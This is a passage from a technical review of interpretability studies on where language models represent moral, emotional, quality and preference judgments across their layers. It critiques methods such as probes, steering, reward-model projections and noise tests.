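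Choosing the best layer separately for each case also hides how the effect varies with depth. Steering that works at layer 14 may work equally well at 20 other layers or at no others. The layer chosen also depends on how steering strength is measured. The team picked the layer with the largest effect per unit of the steering vector's absolute length, because measuring that length relative to the activations would favour late layers, where activations are longer. But a vector of fixed length is longer relative to the activations in early layers, so the team's measure may favour early layers.

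The table compares the three measures in the models where all three are available. The steering layer is the one the team used to check whether steering harmed performance on a general knowledge test. Relative depths are in brackets.

| Model | Highest feature similarity | Separation of Reddit posts | Steering layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 19 (0.59) | Unstable, with reversals | Layer 14 (0.44) |
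| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Layer 15 (0.47) | Grows toward the end for four of five foundations | Layer 14 (0.44) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Layer 23 (0.82), also high at layer 3 (0.11) | Grows toward the end for all five | Layer 3 (0.11) |

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same study could support an early, a late or a U-shaped account, depending on the measure.

### Ethical frameworks in moral reasoning

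The contrast between model families is even sharper in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026). Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reasoned about moral scenarios in four written steps. For each step, another language model divided 100 points among five ethical theories according to how strongly the step drew on them. For example, a step that weighs everyone's welfare would get many points for utilitarianism.

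At each layer, the researchers trained a linear probe on the last token of each step to predict this division of points. They measured the error with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the predicted division is exactly right. The baseline always predicts the step's average division.

| | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer | 63 of 81 (0.78) | 17 of 81 (0.21) |
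| Error at the best layer | 0.123 | 0.137 |
| Error of the baseline | 0.159 | 0.165 |
| Layers within 0.005 of the best | 26 | 14 |

The plateaus around layers 63 and 17 are wide, so the large gap between these layers may matter less than it seems to. At layer 50 of the Llama model, the error was only 0.0007 higher than at layer 63. In the Qwen model, training failed for 23 of the late probes, whose errors rose above 1 and in one case reached 11.77. Huang and colleagues attribute this to unstable optimisation and exclude these layers from their conclusions. The failures begin at layer 57 and affect almost every layer after it, so there is hardly any usable evidence about the Qwen model at the depth where the Llama model did best.

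The two sets of probes also used different texts, because each model wrote its own reasoning. If one model states its ethical approach in obvious words and the other implies it over several sentences, their curves could differ even if both process text in the same way.

The labels are uncertain too. Human annotators' divisions of points had an average cosine similarity of 0.859 with the language model's, but this measure can be high even for quite different divisions when the points are spread widely. For example, an even split of 20 points per theory has a similarity of 0.90 with a division of 35, 25, 20, 12 and 8.

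Huang and colleagues also trained probes on one model and tested them on the other. The error was 0.182 in both directions, worse than the baseline, and they conclude that the representations are largely specific to each model. But this test would probably fail even if the two models represented ethical theories in equivalent ways. Nothing makes separately trained networks use the same coordinates, so the 500th number in a Llama vector need not correspond to the 500th number in a Qwen vector. It would be fairer to fit a mapping between the two models on unrelated text first, and then transfer the probe.

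These probes identify a style of moral reasoning. A utilitarian argument can conclude that an act is right or wrong, so we can't tell from layer 63 or layer 17 where a judgment of right or wrong emerges in either model.

### Harmful and safe statements

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) comes closer to a moral verdict by testing whether 16 models, with 110 million to 9 billion parameters, separate harmful statements from safe ones. One pair contrasts the claim that women are too emotional to lead with the claim that women are effective leaders in many fields.

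Their method, contrast-consistent search, doesn't tell the probe which statements are harmful. The researchers add "Yes" and then "No" to each statement and record the activations for both versions. They then look for a direction along which the two versions receive opposite scores, with p(Yes) close to 1 − p(No), and along which the scores are not all close to 0.5. The belief score for a statement is

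belief = ½ [p(Yes) + 1 − p(No)]

The team used the belief scores to classify statements as harmful or safe and repeated this at every layer. To see whether a model contradicts itself, they also calculated

contradiction = p(safe, Yes) p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) p(harmful, No)

which is high if the probe reads agreement with both statements in a pair, or disagreement with both.

In models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, accuracy reached 62.5 percent at 19 percent of the layers and 75 percent at 1.6 percent of them. In larger models, it reached those levels at 52.4 and 28 percent of the layers. Describing the separation in larger models by a single peak would be misleading because it covers many layers.

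One dataset pairs each statement with its negation, so individual words barely help distinguish harmful statements from safe ones. The word "not" appears in 52.8 percent of the harmful statements and 47.5 percent of the safe ones. A classifier that labeled statements with "not" harmful and the rest safe would be right about 53 percent of the time. To do much better, a probe needs a signal that combines the negation with what it negates. When Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", the consistency and contradiction scores changed far more than they did between negated and reworded pairs. This suggests that the probe was responding to the negation, at least in the larger models.

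However, harmful statements about groups of people are usually also false, and contrast-consistent search was designed to find what a model treats as true. The direction could therefore represent truth, social acceptability or harm. A useful control would add true but cruel statements and false but kind ones. High accuracy also doesn't mean that a model favours the safe statements, because the method counts a clear separation as accurate even when the harmful statements get higher belief scores.

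### Do model families really differ?

Neither model family has a consistent profile across these measures. Llama models peak in the middle layers when researchers match autoencoder features to moral directions, but in late layers when they probe for ethical theories. Qwen models peak either at both ends or late on the first measure, and early on the second. Models within the same family can also differ. On the Reddit posts, separation grows steadily in Qwen2.5-7B but often reverses in the 14B and 32B versions.

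One comparison suggests a real difference between Llama and Qwen. The autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are of the same type, have about 131,000 features each, and were trained on similar mixtures of text, yet their profiles differ. The profiles for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B both peak in the middle layers, even though their autoencoders come from different projects. If the type of autoencoder determined the profile's shape, one would expect the opposite pattern. But this comparison involves only one model size from each family, and the similarity between the two Llama versions is less surprising because one started as a copy of the other.

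Small changes in method can also change the layer at which a concept seems to emerge in the same model. Liga and colleagues measured how strongly models preferred words such as "good" or "wrong" after phrases about comforting or mocking a child. The preference formed at about the same layer for moral acts as for manners, prudence, taste and evidence. It formed later when the prompt ended in "is morally" instead of "is". If one added word can shift the layer, comparisons between models are hard to trust when the prompts differ or the models write their own texts.

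To settle the question, researchers would need to test several models from each family on the same texts, at the same token positions. They would also need to publish the whole curve for each model, with its uncertainty and the accuracy of a probe on the embeddings alone. The tests should include a contrast unrelated to morality, such as texts about cooking versus sport. If Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed a U shape for that contrast too, the shape would reflect how the model or its autoencoders handle subject matter in general. If the U shape appeared only for moral contrasts, and reappeared with newly trained autoencoders, the family difference would be much more convincing.

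## Quality and preference in judge models and reward models

Developers often use one model to evaluate another's output. A judge model is an ordinary language model that receives a text and a rubric and answers with a score, for example from 1 to 5. A reward model doesn't produce words. Its developers replace the matrix that scores possible next tokens with a single list of weights w, which turns the final activations into one number:

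r = w·h(L) + b

Here r is the reward, b is a constant and h(L) is the vector at the answer's last token after the final layer. Developers usually train the whole model on pairs of answers to the same question, where answer A is the one that people preferred. Training minimises

−log σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is small if the preferred answer gets a much higher reward. Developers then use the rewards to choose among several answers or to train a chat model.

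Judge models and reward models evaluate coherence, helpfulness and other qualities that are harder to recognise from single words than sentiment is. But both output their evaluations from the final layer, which might by itself produce a peak in the late layers.

### Judges that score summaries

Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B score 1,600 summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Three experts had already rated every summary on the same four criteria. The team recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the judge gives its score, and split them into features with sparse autoencoders. They called a feature selective if it was active disproportionately often either on summaries that the experts rated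 4 or 5 or on the rest.

For each criterion, only 42 to 87 of the 16,384 autoencoder features in Gemma and 44 to 75 of the 81,920 in Qwen met this condition at layer 53. When the team shuffled the expert ratings, only about 2 to 6 features met it on average, so chance can't explain the result.

The selective features were also partly specific to each criterion. The team split the summaries in half and selected features on each half separately. For the same criterion, the selections overlapped by 86 percent in Gemma and 83 percent in Qwen. For different criteria, the overlap fell to 62 percent in Gemma and 40 percent in Qwen. The judges therefore don't seem to use a single measure of quality for every criterion, although Gemma's criteria still share many features.

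Haldar and colleagues examined layers 16, 31, 40 and 53, which range from about 0.25 to 0.85 in relative depth. In Gemma, the numbers of selective features for coherence at these layers were 0, 3, 64 and 74, a clear late rise. Qwen's pattern was less regular. Its counts fell at layer 40 for every criterion, and it already had many selective features at layer 31, about halfway through the model:

| Criterion | Qwen 3.5, layer 31 | Qwen 3.5, layer 53 |
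|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 34 | 57 |
| Consistency | 54 | 75 |
| Fluency | 57 | 60 |
| Relevance | 50 | 44 |

These counts measure depth only indirectly, because one strong feature can predict quality better than fifty weak ones. The team reports probe results only for layer 53, so we don't know whether quality would be harder to decode at layer 31.

Some of the late features may concern the score itself. According to automatically generated descriptions, 26 percent of Gemma's selective features at layer 53 respond to numbers or quantities, and several respond to rating scales. At layer 31 of Qwen, only 9 percent have numerical descriptions. The difference could also arise because these are different models, but features for numbers would be expected just before a model outputs a number.

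### Stated scores and better probes

The team then trained probes on the selective features at layer 53 to predict the median expert rating. They measured agreement on 320 held-out summaries with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for systematic disagreement.

The probes had an unfair advantage because they learned from the experts' ratings how experts use the scale. The team therefore also fitted a simple model to the same ratings, with only the judge's probabilities for the scores 1 to 5 as input. This model's predictions are labelled "refitted scores" in the table.

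| Criterion | Gemma: stated score | Gemma: refitted score | Gemma: probe | Qwen: stated score | Qwen: refitted score | Qwen: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.38 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.59 |

The probes agreed with the experts more closely than the stated scores did in seven of eight cases, all except Gemma on consistency. The gaps for relevance are small enough to be noise.

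Fluency has the largest gap, but most of it comes from how the judges use the scale. The experts' median fluency rating was 5 for 86 percent of the summaries. Gemma matched the experts on only 13 percent and usually scored lower when it disagreed, perhaps because the rubric asked for no formatting problems and the summaries were all in lower case. Gemma's ranking of the summaries still agreed modestly with the experts'. Refitting the scores removes most of the gap, and the remaining difference of about 0.2 is better evidence than the full gap that the activations contain information about fluency that the score leaves out.

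A probe might also succeed by recognising which of 16 summarisation systems wrote a summary, since the same systems appear in the training and test sets. A probe that used only surface properties, such as length and punctuation, reached at most 0.14, so obvious differences in style are not enough to explain the result. But the evidence is correlational, so the judge may not use these features to produce a score.

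Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar gap in much smaller models. They gave four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters solutions to maths and science problems and asked the models to evaluate them. Probes on the hidden states predicted quality ratings far better than the models' own written scores did. They infer that evaluating a text takes less capacity than generating one.

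The ratings came from a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, which scored each solution on logicality, fluency, factuality, informativeness and consistency with the problem. The probes may therefore have learned biases in DeepSeek-V3's scoring as well as the quality of the solutions. The method is better suited to building an evaluator that needs little compute than to finding where a network represents quality. It ranks the layers by how well a probe does at each one, then adds layers from the top five as long as accuracy improves. Because the resulting classifier can combine several layers, it doesn't show the depth at which quality becomes readable.

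### Relevance to a search query

Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, trained a probe at every layer, so their results show how well relevance can be decoded at each depth. They asked six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters whether a passage answers a search query. Relevance is evaluative only in a limited sense, since it measures how well a passage serves one purpose. A well-written passage about the wrong topic is irrelevant. Still, like other kinds of quality, relevance depends on a relation, here between the query and the passage, that can't be identified from any single word.

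The probes read the last token before the answer. They did poorly in the early layers and best in the middle-to-late ones. For most queries, probe results peaked beyond a relative depth of 0.50, and these peaks were spread over the whole second half of the network. No query appeared in both the training and test sets, so a probe could not succeed by memorizing which passages went with a query.

Bernardelle and colleagues interpret the weak results in early layers as a sign that relevance depends on combining the query, the passage and the instruction. But they read only the last token, so part of the rise in later layers may come from attention moving information to that token, as with sentiment. A classifier that used only the word overlap between query and passage would show how much of the relevance signal is available without any combining.

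As with the summary judges, some models' stated judgments were worse than the probes. Aya-Expanse-8B gave the highest of four relevance grades to 37 percent of the passages it graded, compared with 6 percent for human assessors. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, its grades scored 0.24 and its probe 0.39. Qwen2.5-7B's grades closely followed the human distribution and scored slightly higher than its probe, 0.43 to 0.40. A linear probe on a single layer therefore doesn't always recover everything the model uses to produce its answer.

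The team also trained probes in one language and tested them in another, using queries and passages in English, Chinese, French, Arabic, Japanese, Swahili and Telugu. Transfer worked less well than training and testing in the same language, but it also improved with depth. Within one language, performance peaks were concentrated in the late layers, and for several models most of them fell in the last sixth of the network. The peaks for transfer were spread more evenly from the middle onwards. This is compatible with a signal shared across languages that forms around the middle layers, and a later signal tied to the language or to the answer.

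### Crystallisation depth in reward models

A reward model offers an apparently simple way to follow an evaluation through the layers. Its final weights w define a direction, and one can measure how far the activations at any earlier layer lie along it. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, calls this the Reward Lens. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, the difference at layer l is

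Δ(l) = w·h(l, A) − w·h(l, B)

At the last layer, Δ is the difference between the two rewards. The crystallisation depth is the relative depth at which Δ first reaches half its final value. For example, if two answers' scores end 6 points apart, it is the depth at which they are first 3 points apart.

Nadaf applied the method to two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, both based on 32-layer Llama models with 8 billion parameters. The answer pairs came from RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher reward. The table shows the average crystallisation depth, with the standard deviation across pairs in brackets, and the average size of ArmoRM's final difference.

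| Kind of preference | Skywork: depth | ArmoRM: depth | ArmoRM: final difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.90 (0.11) | 0.78 (0.22) | 0.10 |
| Helpfulness | 0.90 (0.13) | 0.73 (0.26) | 0.08 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 (0.06) | 0.68 (0.24) | 0.05 |
| Correctness | 0.91 (0.11) | 0.64 (0.34) | 0.02 |

Nadaf interprets Skywork's uniform figures as a sign of a single preference mechanism near the output, and attributes ArmoRM's earlier and more variable figures to its design. ArmoRM scores an answer on 19 objectives, then weights these scores according to the prompt. Nadaf's library uses the plain average of the 19 directions as w, so the projection doesn't track the weighted reward that ArmoRM gives.

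The definition may account for some of ArmoRM's early depths. If the final difference is close to zero, a random fluctuation in an early layer can exceed half of it. The four kinds of preference fit this explanation, since those with smaller final differences appear to crystallise earlier. Four averages are too few to prove it, but it would be easy to check by leaving out pairs with tiny final differences.

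### Projection and trained probes

Skywork's figure of about 0.90 has different problems, one of which is that activations tend to grow with depth. If they grew eightfold by doubling three times at even intervals, roughly as they do in OLMo-2 1B, and Δ grew in proportion, the two answers would be equally easy to tell apart at every layer. But Δ would reach half of its final value only after the second doubling, at a relative depth of 0.67.

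A change of direction between layers could raise the measured depth further. Training requires only the final vector to line up with w, so earlier layers may represent the same preference along another direction. For example, at layer 12 the better answer might differ from the worse one by 5 units along one axis, while w points along a second. If an MLP in layer 29 then reads the first axis and writes the result along the second, Δ would be zero until layer 29 and then jump, giving a depth of 0.91. A probe trained at layer 12 would still separate the answers perfectly.

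Crystallisation depth therefore measures the layer at which a preference reaches the form that the final read-out needs. Finding the layer where the preference first becomes readable requires training a new probe at every layer, with the usual controls for what a probe can learn by itself.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, compared a few layers in each of two reward models. They trained linear classifiers for six properties of an answer: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They tested layers 4, 12, 24 and 32 of a 32-layer Llama-based model, and layers 4, 8, 14 and 18 of an 18-layer Gemma-based model. The last layer was consistently the best.

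This supports a late peak, because these classifiers didn't depend on the direction of w. But with so few layers tested, the peak could lie anywhere in roughly the last quarter of either model. The last layer could also score highest even if scores had hardly risen since the middle layers, so the result is weak evidence about onset. Running both methods at every layer of Skywork would show how much of the 0.90 comes from the projection.

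In Nadaf's projection, the MLPs in the last three layers contribute most to Skywork's reward. But when Nadaf intervened by swapping single components between the two answers of one helpfulness pair, the first layer's MLP had the largest effect, about 30 points, and the late MLPs had almost none.

The effect of 30 in the first layer probably means that the exchange scrambled information that all later layers depend on, since the average difference between two answers in the helpfulness pairs is only 6.4 points. It doesn't show that preferences form in that layer. For a correctness pair, the largest effects came from attention in layers 9, 11 and 14. Only one pair was tested for each kind of preference, so these results mainly show that a large contribution along w is a poor guide to causal importance.

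### Preference benchmarks

RewardBench and similar tests count how often a reward model ranks two answers correctly. This count doesn't show whether the model ranked an answer higher because it was correct or because it was short. Huo and colleagues combined their six probing tasks into a benchmark, MRMBench, to distinguish such reasons.

They also tested whether MRMBench accuracy tracks how useful a reward model is for training. They trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs each, used each one to train the same chat model, and measured how often the new answers beat the old ones. This win rate correlated with accuracy on MRMBench at 0.89, on RM-Bench (another ranking test) at 0.78, and on RewardBench at 0.34. The properties readable in a reward model's last layer therefore seem to be related to its usefulness for training. But the ten models differed mainly in the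 amount of data, and more data could improve the probes and the chat model separately.

Accuracy on single properties can also be misleading. Five of the reward models score exactly 90.9 percent on the two-way complexity task. About 87 percent of its training examples are labeled "basic", so the shared score may be what a classifier gets by always choosing that label.

### Predicting success

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* describes something that sounds like an evaluation but appears near the very beginning of the network. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a value probe to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. With r equal to 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value of the text s(t) up to token t is

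V(s(t)) = E[r | s(t)]

which is the probability that the model will succeed if it continues from there. During training, each prediction moves toward the prediction at the next token, and the last one moves toward the actual result.

The team tested the probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. They focused on layers 2 to 4, which are in the first tenth of a 48-layer model such as Qwen2.5-14B. The probe was almost as accurate when it used fewer than 1 percent of the neurons (single numbers in the activation vector). The team calls the neurons it kept "value neurons", by analogy with neurons in the brain that track how good an option is.

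At that point in the text, however, there is no answer for the model to judge. The probe can only estimate how hard the question is for this model, which is separate from whether the model can recognise a good answer. Across four models and two sets of questions, the value neurons had an average AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. For the smallest model, question length did better on both sets. An early layer could plausibly encode question length without evaluating anything.

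In Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, setting value neurons to zero (the top 1 percent in a single layer) lowered accuracy on maths problems from 75.2 percent to between 1.2 and 37.0 percent, depending on the layer. Removing random neurons lowered it by at most 1.8 points. Removing value neurons in layer 2 had little effect on factual recall, which Xu and colleagues take as a hint that these neurons are related to reward. But the same pattern would appear if the neurons carried information needed to work through a problem. The researchers call these experiments preliminary and note that the chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations.

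Two further results come closer to judging quality. At the end of a completed response, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8, although a probe could still benefit from knowing that a question was easy. The team also trained a probe on the change in value from one paragraph of reasoning to the next:

δ(t) = γV(s(t)) − V(s(t−1))

where γ is a discount factor just below or equal to 1. The difficulty of the question affects both terms, so it largely cancels, and what remains is whether the latest paragraph helped. The team calls the neurons behind this probe "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells that signal unexpected rewards.

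When this probe chose among four candidate paragraphs at each step, average accuracy on maths problems across three models was 72.3 percent, compared with 66.1 percent for random choice, so it can distinguish useful steps to some extent. But its correlation with the measured changes in value was modest, averaging 0.28 across the layers of one model even with small changes excluded.

### Abstractness or a score at the end

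In these studies, signals for quality, relevance and preference tend to peak in the second half of the network, often near the end, whereas several studies of sentiment and emotion found peaks or plateaus around the middle. Quality may form later because it is more abstract. A summary is coherent only if its sentences fit together, so the model has to relate them before coherence can be readable. This could explain why the signal appears later, but it explains less well why the signal keeps growing into the last fifth of the network, long after attention could have compared every sentence.

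The request for a score could explain the late growth. Maheswaran and Desarkar found that an instruction to identify the emotion in a tweet could move the peak from early layers to late ones. The summary and relevance studies read the activations just before the model gives a score, so the request may also explain their late peaks.

One could separate the two explanations by asking a judge to rate the same summaries for sentiment in one run and coherence in another, with the request placed after the summary. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations within the summary would be identical in both runs. If coherence still peaked at a later layer than sentiment within the summary, abstractness would be the likely reason. If the peaks differed only after the request, the likely reason would be the task.

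Reward models already provide a rough version of this test, because some of the properties they respond to, such as the length of an answer, are much less abstract than others. Skywork's preferences crystallised at 0.93 for verbosity, slightly later than for correctness or safety, and the last layer was also best for verbosity in the comparison by Huo and colleagues. If abstractness determined the depth, verbosity should come clearly earlier than correctness, even though preferring a shorter answer takes some judgment about whether the extra detail was useful. The late figures for reward models are therefore probably due more to the position of the read-out than to the abstractness of the preferences.

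## Experiments that hold the words fixed and change the context

Most of the layer curves for sentiment and morality come from texts whose vocabulary changes along with the evaluation. A network that only detects the word "betrayed" can separate "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman" without evaluating either act, but it would also misclassify "She never betrayed the woman" as a betrayal. If the words stay almost the same and the reading still follows the meaning, the network must have combined the words, which is much closer to having an abstract concept.

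Banning the obvious words from a text isn't enough to rule out word detection, because stories about grief, for example, share much of their vocabulary even if none of them contains the word "grief". *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) studied static word vectors, which represent each word by one fixed list of numbers learned from the words that tend to appear near it. One test used stories about twelve emotions, written by a language model instructed never to name the emotion or use a direct synonym. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of all the words in each story, which discards their order. On new topics, these averages were enough to identify the right emotion in 41 to 51 percent of the stories, compared with 8.3 percent for random guessing.

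But an average of this kind can only add words up. If e(i) is the vector of word i and w holds the weights of a linear probe, then

w · (1/n) Σ e(i) = (1/n) Σ w · e(i)

Replacing one word with another therefore changes the score by the same amount in every sentence of n words. But changing "wealthy" to "hungry" makes it kinder to give bread to a wealthy stranger and worse to steal bread from one, so no sum over single words can get both comparisons right.

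### Moral sentences with the same verb

For the study of OLMo-2 1B, Reblitz-Richardson wrote 200 pairs of sentences that share a verb and most of their other words. There are 50 pairs of each of four kinds:

| What changes | Example | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | A woman lies to her parents to affect her brother | "protect" | "humiliate" |
| Recipient | A man gives his last loaf to a stranger | "hungry" | "wealthy" |
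| Consequence | A man keeps a secret to keep his sister in some state | "safe" | "hurt" |
| Role | A judge accepts a gift to free a prisoner | "innocent" | "guilty" |

Reblitz-Richardson excluded 47 strongly charged words, such as "murder" and "torture". The remaining contrasts use milder words than "betrayed", but "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are still unpleasant. Some of the labels are also debatable. Giving bread to a wealthy stranger is less generous than giving it to a hungry one, but few people would call it wrong.

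Probes could distinguish the sentences in the 240 pairs with one loaded word, such as "betrayed" versus "greeted", at nearly every layer. For the pairs that need context, the best layers settled at 8 to 10 of 16 early in training and stayed there for as long as Reblitz-Richardson tracked them. In the finished model, layer 7 was best, with an accuracy of 0.858. With only 400 sentences, the standard error is at least 1.7 percentage points, which is too large to rank neighbouring layers with confidence. The results still place the signal around the middle of the network, at a relative depth of roughly 0.4 to 0.6.

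### Transfer to a new kind of sentence

A probe could still succeed by learning which contrasting words go with which label. To prevent this, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three of the four kinds of sentence and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost none of its contrasting words with the others. In the finished model, accuracy averaged 0.848 and ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, almost as high as without the restriction. A bag-of-words classifier, whose only input is which words a sentence contains, reached 0.598 on the same test.

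The bag-of-words classifier is a weak baseline here. It treats "hurt" and "humiliate" as unrelated, so learning about one doesn't help it with the other. A language model's embeddings represent similar words by similar vectors, so a probe could learn that unpleasant words go with bad acts and apply this to unpleasant words that weren't in its training data. Static word vectors like those Barenholtz used, or a probe on the model's own embeddings, would be a fairer baseline.

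The sentences about recipients help address this objection. "Hungry" is the less pleasant word, but it appears in the description of the better act. In another pair, a woman offers her coat to a "shivering child" or a "bored heir". A probe that reacted only to unpleasant words should get such pairs backwards, yet transfer accuracy was at least 0.80 for every kind of sentence.

The strength of this evidence depends on the scoring. Reblitz-Richardson scored the bag-of-words classifier by its accuracy or one minus its accuracy, whichever was higher. Under that rule, a probe that got nearly every pair backwards would also score well. Sentences about giving to and stealing from the same strangers would settle the matter, because a probe that always responded to "hungry" in the same way could not get both right.

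### Order of appearance during training

Reblitz-Richardson also examined the model every 1,000 steps during its first 36,000 training steps, which cover about 3.5 percent of its training text. The comparison included pairs that differ in sentiment ("excellent food" and "terrible food") and pairs in which one sentence is ungrammatical. The table shows when accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, first reached 0.70.

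| Sentence pairs | First step at 0.70 | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy from words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral, one loaded word | 1,000 | 0.960 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment | 2,000 | 0.976 | 0.80 |
| Moral, context needed | 5,000 | 0.769 | 0.63 |
| Grammar | 6,000 | 0.774 | 0.59 |

The easier a set of pairs is to separate by single words, the earlier the model reaches 0.70 on it. The order matches the last column exactly, and the last set to reach 0.70 isn't evaluative. So although the model seems to progress from recognising moral words to understanding moral situations, Reblitz-Richardson treats the order as a description and bases the case for context on the transfer test. Transfer accuracy was 0.55 in the untrained network, close to chance. It rose to 0.67 by step 2,000 and 0.78 by step 5,000, then levelled off at about 0.82 from step 9,000.

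The two sets of pairs that require combining words both level off near 0.77. This may be the limit of what a billion-parameter model represents, or of what a linear probe can recover from an average over a whole sentence. Reblitz-Richardson proposes repeating the experiment on larger models to find out, but has not yet tested the contextual pairs on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3. The middle peak is therefore a result about one small model, tested only on English sentences.

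### The noise test

Accuracy on the loaded-word pairs hardly changes after the first 4,000 steps, so it can't show whether the representation continues to develop. Reblitz-Richardson therefore added random noise of size σ to every number in the activations and found the smallest σ that pushed each probe's accuracy below 0.6. A representation that tolerates more noise might separate the two kinds of sentence by a wider margin, or store the distinction along several directions.

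At step 36,000, probes in the early layers failed at an average noise of 1.4, those in the middle layers at 3.0 and those in the late layers at 10.0. These results at first suggested that moral information becomes more robust with depth.

The problem is that activations grow eightfold with depth. If a typical activation has size 1 in an early layer and size 8 in a late one, noise of size 2 is twice the size of the early activation but only a quarter of the size of the late one. The early probe would fail first even if both layers represented the distinction equally well.

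To correct for this, Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the activations at each layer to the same typical size, retrained the probes and repeated the test. Without the correction, late layers tolerated up to 14.7 times as much noise as early ones, depending on the checkpoint. With it, the ratio stayed near 2. At 8 of the 37 checkpoints, tolerance no longer rose consistently from early to middle to late layers. Even the remaining factor of 2 may not reflect robustness, because the same noise can affect two layers differently if their activations are spread out differently.

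The correction also removed most of the apparent change during training. Average noise tolerance had seemed to fall from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, but the corrected figures were 13.8 and 15.0.

Comparisons at a fixed layer are safer. Reblitz-Richardson trained three copies of the model from the checkpoint at step 1,000: one on fables and fairy tales, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on writings by Darwin. Probe accuracy ended between 0.74 and 0.75 in all three, but the copy trained on moral statements tolerated the least noise. Its activations were also slightly smaller, and correcting for this removed about two-thirds of the gap in noise tolerance. The remaining difference from the copy trained on stories was barely statistically significant. The experiment suggests that training data can change how robust a moral distinction is without changing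 how accurately a probe reads it, but it doesn't help show where in the network the distinction is.

In an exploratory test on OLMo-3 7B, interventions had their largest effect at layer 0, although the loaded-word pairs were most readable at layer 10 of 32. As with the first MLP in Nadaf's reward model, an intervention that early may simply disrupt all the later layers. Reblitz-Richardson had no control for this and doesn't count the result as evidence.

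### Anthropic's emotion vectors

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied context in a far more capable model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", they had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. They asked it to convey the emotion through actions, sensations and dialogue without naming it.

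The team then ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations at each layer, starting from the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion is the average for its stories minus the average for the stories about all emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues, since these probably reflect differences between texts other than emotion. For most analyses, they used vectors from about two-thirds of the way through the model.

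Barenholtz analysed stories from a replication that used the same instructions. Static word vectors succeeded on these stories, so the ban on naming emotions doesn't guarantee that Claude's vectors capture more than vocabulary. But even if the vectors were derived from differences in vocabulary, they could still respond to context when the team applied them to new text. Barenholtz suggests looking for evidence about the model itself in Anthropic's steering results and in prompts where only a quantity changes.

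The vector for fear lies close to the one for anxiety, while the vectors for joy and sadness point in roughly opposite directions. The main axis of variation corresponds to valence and the next to arousal. Positions along these axes correlate with human ratings of 45 of the words, at 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether this arrangement depends on depth by comparing the similarities between every pair of emotions across 14 layers in the central part of the model. The arrangement was stable from the early-middle layers to the late ones. This is weak evidence about when evaluation emerges, because the team expects that simple word embeddings would produce a similar arrangement. The relations between "happy", "sad" and "afraid" can stay the same from layer to layer while the model's representation of what a particular sentence means changes.

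### How context changes the reading

Four experiments compared how strongly these vectors were active at different layers while the words stayed nearly or completely the same.

| What changes | Where the team measured | Early layers | Later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marriage has been "good" or "hard" | An identical sentence about a party | Almost no difference | "Happy" is higher after "good" |
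| A user took 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol | The rest of the user's message | No clear difference | "Terrified" is higher for 8,000 mg |
| A user is or is not feeling an emotion | The emotion word | Similar activation | Near zero for "not feeling" |
| Two people have different emotions | A later reference to one of them | Low activation | That person's emotion becomes active |

In the party example, a user describes the marriage using the word "good" or "hard" and then writes, "We're throwing a big anniversary party tomorrow". At "good" and "hard", the difference between the two versions was largest in the early layers. In the party sentence, it appeared mainly in the late layers, peaking at "throwing" and continuing at a lower level. The tokens in this sentence are identical in both versions, so the difference can't come from their embeddings, and attention must have brought information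 from the earlier sentence. That information may have been little more than the unpleasantness of "hard". The result therefore shows that the reading depends on context, but not that the model inferred what a party means for a struggling couple.

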